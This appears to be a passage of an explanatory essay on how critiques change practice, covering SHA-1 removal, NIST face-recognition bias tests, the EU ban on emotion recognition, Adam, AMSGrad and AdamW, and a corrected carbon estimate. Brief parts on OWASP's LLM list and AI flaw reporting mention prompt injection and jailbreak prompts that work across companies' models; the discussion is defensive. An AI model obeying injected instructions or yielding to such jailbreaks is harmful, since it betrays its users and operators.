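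A distant deadline can affect developers early. In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, msirringhaus, a contributor to Mozilla's cryptographic library, proposed starting the removal well before 2031 because certification is slow and some stored data depends on SHA-1.

Browser makers can penalize websites more immediately. When Chrome shows a warning in place of a website, the owner loses visitors that day, even if the owner doesn't know about NIST. Only a handful of companies make the main browsers, so few people have to agree on the change. But browser makers also have to consider customers who are slow to switch. Chrome, for example, let companies allow SHA-1 on their internal networks until 2019.

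Nobody in AI has quite this position. Hugging Face comes closest because so many developers download models from it, but it only warns about suspicious pickle files. The PyTorch Foundation has taken over safetensors, a safer format, but it can't make anyone use it.

### Tests, lists and flaw reports

NIST has a long-running test of face recognition. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa applications and border records. When the software compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, depending on the algorithm. False match rates were high for African and East Asian faces and low for Eastern European ones, while the rates of missed matches varied much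 less between groups.

Many algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data mattered, though the study did not establish the cause. Some of the most accurate programs for searching a large collection had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. The gap was therefore avoidable, at least on good photographs, and the results showed buyers which products avoided it.

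NIST has kept the test open and publishes results by sex, age and region of birth for the algorithms that developers submit. Overall accuracy is much higher in later rounds. Many algorithms still produce more false matches among women, older people and people born in parts of Africa and Asia, but the gap varies widely between products. Like New York's law on hiring tools, NIST sets no pass mark, and it does not stop anyone from buying an algorithm that performs poorly. The 2019 study was already public when the Home Office installed biased search software for the police in 2021.

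The best-known list of risks for language models comes from OWASP, a non-profit. Security testers have used its ranking of common web flaws for two decades. In August 2023, eleven months after Willison named prompt injection, OWASP published its first top ten for language-model applications and ranked that flaw first. Prompt injection also headed the 2025 edition, in which OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. OWASP added a separate list for agents in December 2025.

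Eleven months is fast compared with the response to SHA-1, but a list of problems can be published sooner than a standard that requires a solution. NIST could tell agencies to adopt SHA-2 in 2006 because it had already specified SHA-2. OWASP has no safe model to recommend, though it can recommend limits on what a model may do. Purchasers can also put its lists in their contracts. A voluntary list can gain force when an organization with bargaining power adopts it, and the payment-card industry's security rules have cited OWASP's guidance on web applications.

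NIST was at an earlier stage with agents in 2026. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. NIST had also proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. That project could have more effect than a new guide, since federal agencies already have to apply the controls. But buyers can't yet use requests for comments and plans as a reason to reject a product.

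AI models also lack the settled route for reporting flaws that ordinary software has. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes. People who find flaws would submit standard reports with details such as the model version and the steps to reproduce the problem. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just conventional security holes, and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass reports to every company affected.

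The third proposal addresses a difference between models and most software. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so reporting it to a single maintainer leaves the others exposed. Bias and flattery are harder to handle this way, because the finding is a rate over many answers and the parties may disagree about what rate counts as a flaw. Model makers could also dispute entries in a new catalogue by calling the behaviour intended, as Anyscale did with Ray.

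### From a psychology review to a European ban

Scientific criticism can also reach the law, and one well-documented case concerns software that claims to read people's emotions from their faces. Some companies sell it for uses such as judging job applicants or pupils' attention. In July 2019 Barrett, Adolphs and three other scientists published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than 1,000 studies. It found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A program that labels every scowl as anger would miss most angry people and wrongly label some calm ones as angry. The review grouped the shortcomings of the evidence into limited reliability, lack of specificity, and limited generalisability across cultures and situations.

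Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition to new customers of its face service in June 2022, nearly three years later, and gave existing customers another year. It cited experts' concerns about the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are and about how well such inferences carry over between regions and groups of people. It kept the technology for some uses, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. That exception is easier to defend because the user chooses to receive the guess and nobody else uses it to make decisions about the user.

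The European Union took longer, and its first proposal was much milder. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed mainly that people be told when such software was analysing them. Two months later, the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit emotion recognition by police, at borders, in workplaces and in schools. After negotiations with governments, the final AI Act bans it only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, five years and seven months after the review. From that August, violations could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

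The preamble to the Act lists three key shortcomings of these systems, which match the three headings almost word for word. The legislators may have got them from an intermediary, but the overlap is too close to be a coincidence. The science was not their only reason for the ban, since the software is just as unreliable in shops, which the ban does not cover. The preamble also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils, which explains why the ban is limited to workplaces and schools.

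### Why the European Union postponed its other rules

The ban took effect on time because it required companies to stop doing something, whereas most of the AI Act requires them to do something well. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, lending or policing, must manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't define. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to fill in the details by writing technical standards by April 2025. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have complied.

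The standards were late, and most were unfinished when the Commission proposed postponing the duties in November 2025. Under its proposal, the duties would start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates alone. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have applied.

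| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, lending and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

Companies had a fair argument for the delay. Without standards, each would have had to guess what accuracy or oversight a regulator would accept, and small firms can least afford to guess wrong and rebuild a product. But relying on the presumption was always optional. A company could have documented its data, tested its error rates for different groups and explained its reasoning to regulators without waiting for a standard. For face-matching software, it could have used NIST's face recognition results, which had been available for years.

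The delay also gives companies less reason to hurry, and it may let more systems avoid the requirements even after they take effect. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. The delay affects emotion recognition too, because the Act classes most uses of it outside workplaces and schools as high-risk. A shop that infers its customers' emotions from their faces will not have to use a system that meets these requirements until December 2027, more than eight years after the review.

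## When should practice not follow the critics?

Practice should not follow the critics when a flaw hardly shows in actual use and the proposed repair doesn't improve results. The European ban on emotion recognition drew on studies of how people's faces behave. Critics of a training method may instead prove that it fails on some mathematical problem, without showing that the problem arises in practice. Adam, a training method used in much of modern deep learning, drew one criticism of this kind and another about ordinary training runs. Developers mostly ignored the first and acted on the second, and the evidence so far supports both choices.

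### How Adam works

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest method, gradient descent, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a rule that adapts the size of the step to each weight. At step *t* it calculates

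*m*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub>

*v*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − α × *m̂*<sub>t</sub> / (√*v̂*<sub>t</sub> + ε)

Here θ is the weight and *g* its gradient. The momentum *m* is a running average of recent gradients, and *v* is a running average of their squares. β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub>, usually 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly older values fade from the averages, so *m* reflects roughly the last 10 steps and *v* the last 1,000. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The program corrects this by dividing them by 1 − β<sub>1</sub><sup>t</sup> and 1 − β<sub>2</sub><sup>t</sup>, which gives *m̂* and *v̂*. The learning rate α, often 0.001, sets the overall size of the steps, and ε is a tiny number that prevents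 division by zero.

Dividing by √*v̂* evens out the step sizes. If a weight's gradient is always 10, *m̂* and √*v̂* are both 10, and the weight moves by the learning rate, 0.001. If the gradient is always 0.1, the weight also moves by 0.001. A developer can therefore use one learning rate for weights whose gradients differ greatly in size.

### A proof that Adam can fail

Kingma and Ba also gave a proof that Adam converges, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found that the proof wrongly assumed that the effective step size, α/√*v*, never grows. It can grow whenever recent gradients are smaller than earlier ones.

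They then constructed a problem that Adam gets wrong. It has a single weight *x*, which must stay between −1 and 1, and the gradient repeats the cycle *C*, −1, −1, where *C* is greater than 2. With *C* = 3, the losses over one cycle add up to 3*x* − *x* − *x* = *x*, so the best choice is *x* = −1. If Adam runs without momentum (β<sub>1</sub> = 0) and with β<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the value the proof uses for this *C*, its moves settle into a pattern after a few cycles.

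| Step in the cycle | Gradient | *v* | Move, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 down |
| Second | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 up |
| Third | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 up |

The weight rises by about 0.68α in each cycle until it reaches 1, the worst point allowed. The large gradient raises *v* at the same step where it should move the weight furthest, and its effect on *v* has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive.

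The proposed fix, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest *v* so far instead of the current one. In the example, that value stays at 8.21, so the weight moves down by 1.05α and then up by 0.35α twice, a net move in the right direction. The paper won a best-paper award at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

Reddi and colleagues proved that such a problem exists for any fixed settings in which β<sub>1</sub> is smaller than √β<sub>2</sub>, which includes nearly all the settings people use. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the result to every fixed β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> below 1, so the criticism is mathematically stronger now than when it first appeared.

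### Why few people adopted AMSGrad

Heilman and Mohanty remark that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. One reason is that the failure rarely arises at ordinary settings. Their formulas for the three-step cycle let readers calculate which values of *C* make Adam move in the wrong direction.

| β<sub>1</sub> | β<sub>2</sub> | Adam goes the wrong way if *C* is between |
|---|---|---|
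| 0 | 0.1 | 2 and about 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2 and about 2.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 2 and about 2.00005 |

At the usual settings, shown in the last row, Adam fails only when the large gradient almost exactly balances the two small ones. The two ends of the range are then nearly equally good, so ending up at the wrong one barely increases the loss.

The failure is easier to provoke when large gradients are rarer. Reddi and colleagues ran Adam with β<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and β<sub>2</sub> = 0.99 on a problem whose gradient was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam moved to the wrong end of the allowed range. Even there, the large gradient outweighed the other 100 combined by only 1%. They argued that some real training data is similar, with rare but informative batches, and that the flaw could at least slow training. That is plausible, but only tests on real tasks could show how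 often it matters.

AMSGrad did better in its proposers' own tests, but these used small models on two simple image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The teaching group fast.ai reported in *AdamW and Super-convergence is now the fastest way to train neural nets* (2018) that AMSGrad consistently brought no gain in accuracy or any other relevant measure. According to a reply in *AdamW and Super-convergence blog*, a thread on the group's forum, it did the most harm on language tasks.

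Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), who had not invented any of the methods they tested, ran a larger comparison in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. They trained models with 15 optimisers (methods like Adam) on eight tasks, in 53,760 runs. No newer method beat Adam significantly and consistently, and AMSGrad did badly at its default settings. But even the largest tasks took only a few hours on an old graphics chip, so the results are weak evidence about language models that train for months.

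AMSGrad does help in some cases. *microAI* (2022), a tool for calculating the forces on particles in tiny channels, was hard to train stably with Adam but trained stably with AMSGrad. PyTorch offers AMSGrad as a setting of its Adam optimiser that takes one word of code to turn on, so lock-in can't explain why it remained rare.

AMSGrad uses more memory than Adam, and the difference grows with the size of the model. Adam keeps two running values for each weight, and AMSGrad as usually written adds a third, the largest *v* so far. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at four bytes each, the third value takes another 280 gigabytes of memory during training, and most testers did not find a benefit from it.

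The repair, AMSGrad, also had weaker theoretical support than it first seemed to. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) found a mistake in AMSGrad's convergence proof and offered ways to fix it. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructed a simple problem on which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points.

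### A proof on Adam's side

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explained how Adam could work so well despite the counterexamples. Reddi and colleagues fix β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> first and then look for a problem on which Adam fails with those settings. Developers instead start with a dataset and a model, and can adjust the settings until training works. No single choice of settings works for every problem, but each problem may still have settings that work.

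Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed problem Adam converges if β<sub>2</sub> is large enough and β<sub>1</sub> is below √β<sub>2</sub>. In general it only gets close to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best point. They also tried 2,500 combinations of β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> on each of several tasks. In the bad region, where both were small, the error was 70 times as high as in the good region on a problem designed to cause trouble, and about 1.4 times as high on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

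This proof does not fully justify what developers do either. It requires a β<sub>2</sub> that depends on the number of batches in the dataset. By Zhang and colleagues' practical estimate, 1 − β<sub>2</sub> must be about a thousand times smaller when there are ten times as many batches. A later version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), still requires β<sub>2</sub> to approach 1 as the number of batches grows. But the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all reported a β<sub>2</sub> of 0.95, lower than the usual 0.999. Their best evidence that Adam worked was that the loss fell during training. The proof is most useful as a reason to try raising β<sub>2</sub> before replacing Adam when it is unstable.

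### The criticism that developers accepted

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. With plain gradient descent, shrinking the weight directly gives the same result as adding a multiple of the weight to its gradient, once the decay strength is adjusted. Popular libraries therefore implemented the gradient version and called it weight decay.

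*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that L2 regularization and weight decay are not the same in Adam. Adam divides the whole gradient by √*v̂*, including the L2 term meant to shrink the weight, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the developer intended and weights with small gradients shrink more. The paper's fix, AdamW, leaves the decay out of the gradient and subtracts it separately.

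*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out both rules in the form that current libraries use, in which the decay λ is multiplied by the learning rate. Ignoring momentum and ε, each step shrinks the weight by

α × λ × θ / √*v̂* in the old form, and α × λ × θ in AdamW.

Suppose that the learning rate is 0.001, the decay is 0.01 and the weight is 1.

| | Gradient scale √*v̂* = 10 | Gradient scale √*v̂* = 0.1 |
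|---|---|---|
| Old form, one step | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| AdamW, one step | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Old form, weight left after 10,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| AdamW, weight left after 10,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last two rows cover the case where only decay changes the weight. The old form shrinks one weight a hundred times as fast as the other, even though the developer set the same decay for both.

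Unlike Reddi and colleagues' counterexample, this happens at ordinary settings in every run that combines Adam with the old form of decay. On CIFAR-10, Adam's best results with the old form were about as good as those without any decay. AdamW cut test error by a relative 15%, both there and on a shrunken version of ImageNet. It also made tuning easier, because a developer could change the learning rate without having to find a new decay.

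Other researchers soon reported gains. One team classifying brain signals sent Loshchilov and Hutter a comparison in which AdamW raised accuracy from 71.37% to 73.68% with one model and from 61.34% to 72.04% with another. In a separate comparison on image tasks, the direct form of decay did better wherever the two forms differed. Volunteers wrote versions for PyTorch, TensorFlow and other libraries, and OpenAI researchers used AdamW in 2018 to train the first GPT model.

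The switch took developers little work. AdamW needs no extra memory, and they only had to change the optimiser's name and choose a new decay value, because the old value had a different effect. PyTorch kept the old behaviour under the name Adam and added the corrected version as AdamW. Existing programs therefore behaved as before, but anyone who sets a decay in PyTorch's ordinary Adam still gets the old form of decay by default.

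### What do recent models use?

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls AdamW the default in many deep-learning frameworks. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, two open models of 2025, were trained with it. But some developers switched that year to Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights together instead of one weight at a time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of it, and Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish which optimisers they use for their leading models, so the open models of 2025 may not be typical.

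Developers moved to Muon for faster training, not because of the convergence proof. Heilman and Mohanty show that Muon, like AdamW, fails on a version of the three-step problem, so developers who switched accepted the same theoretical flaw.

### An estimate that was too high

Sometimes the critics have a fact wrong. In 2019 Google researchers described the Evolved Transformer, a language-model design they found by neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of designs. The same year, Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that such a search emits 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

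The Google researchers had not reported their energy use. Strubell and colleagues therefore estimated it from the published number of training steps and the time the full-sized model needed per step, assuming ordinary graphics chips and average American electricity. David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The search had used much smaller models than the estimate assumed, which accounted for a factor of about 19. More efficient chips and data centres accounted for a further factor of about five.

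Patterson's team had an interest in a low figure, and it included David So, who had led the original search. But the team also had the records, and its main correction concerns the size of the models, which is a matter of fact. Its figure is better, though outsiders could not easily check it.

The old number had become less accurate as it spread. MIT Technology Review's 2019 headline attributed the five cars' worth of emissions to training a single AI model, although Strubell and colleagues had estimated about 650 kilograms for one training run of BERT, a well-known language model of the time. Google calculated that training the Evolved Transformer once on efficient equipment emits about 2.4 kilograms, so mistaking the search estimate for the emissions from training overstates them by a factor of almost 120,000.

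A year after the correction, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) still warned in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that some published estimates had been off by 100 to 100,000 times. It is unclear how often people repeat the 2019 figure today. A recalculation in a new paper does not change the articles that quoted the old figure, much as the corrections to European laws did not reach the training data that Gracia examined.

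Strubell and colleagues had asked researchers to report how much computing their models needed, and that recommendation still holds despite the error. Patterson's team asked researchers in both of its papers to publish energy use or emissions. If Google had done so in 2019, nobody would have needed to guess its energy use. A developer would have been wrong to give up architecture search because of the five-car figure, but not wrong to start measuring energy.

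### Judging a criticism

A practitioner can first check whether the flaw appears at the settings they use. Adam's users could do this by training the same model with and without AMSGrad and comparing the losses. But the comparison has to measure the harm the critics describe. The overall error rate of Microsoft's face-analysis service, for example, was much lower than its error rate on darker-skinned women.

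Checking whether a failure occurs in practice is also misleading when someone can cause it on purpose. Training data is not chosen to make Adam fail, so a problem that arises only when gradients almost exactly cancel out is rarely worth much effort. An attacker, however, will look for the one unusual input that breaks a system. Nobody had shown the Dual EC random number generator failing in ordinary use before 2013, because anyone who held the secret number that made its output predictable had good reason to keep quiet. For security flaws, it is more useful to ask what an attacker could gain than how often the failure has occurred.

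Whether to adopt a repair also depends on how much work it takes, what new faults it brings, and whether it breaks continuity with past results. Switching to AdamW took almost no work, while researchers who drop BLEU lose their comparisons with earlier papers. If Adam trains a model badly, the developer who chose it loses time and money, and can weigh that loss against the drawbacks of a repair. Where the harm falls on others, as in the invented hospital, the company that sells the product is a poor judge of whether the repair is worthwhile.

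Replication is the hardest of these checks to interpret. Several groups confirmed the benefit of AdamW, while others looked for a benefit from AMSGrad and mostly found none. Nobody outside Google could have properly replicated the emissions estimate in 2019, because the necessary data was private. An absence of replications may mean only that nobody has tried, and it can be better to check a claim directly than to wait for one. In the months between the LessWrong post on SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's confirmation, any company quoting scores on that benchmark could have read a few of the tasks itself.
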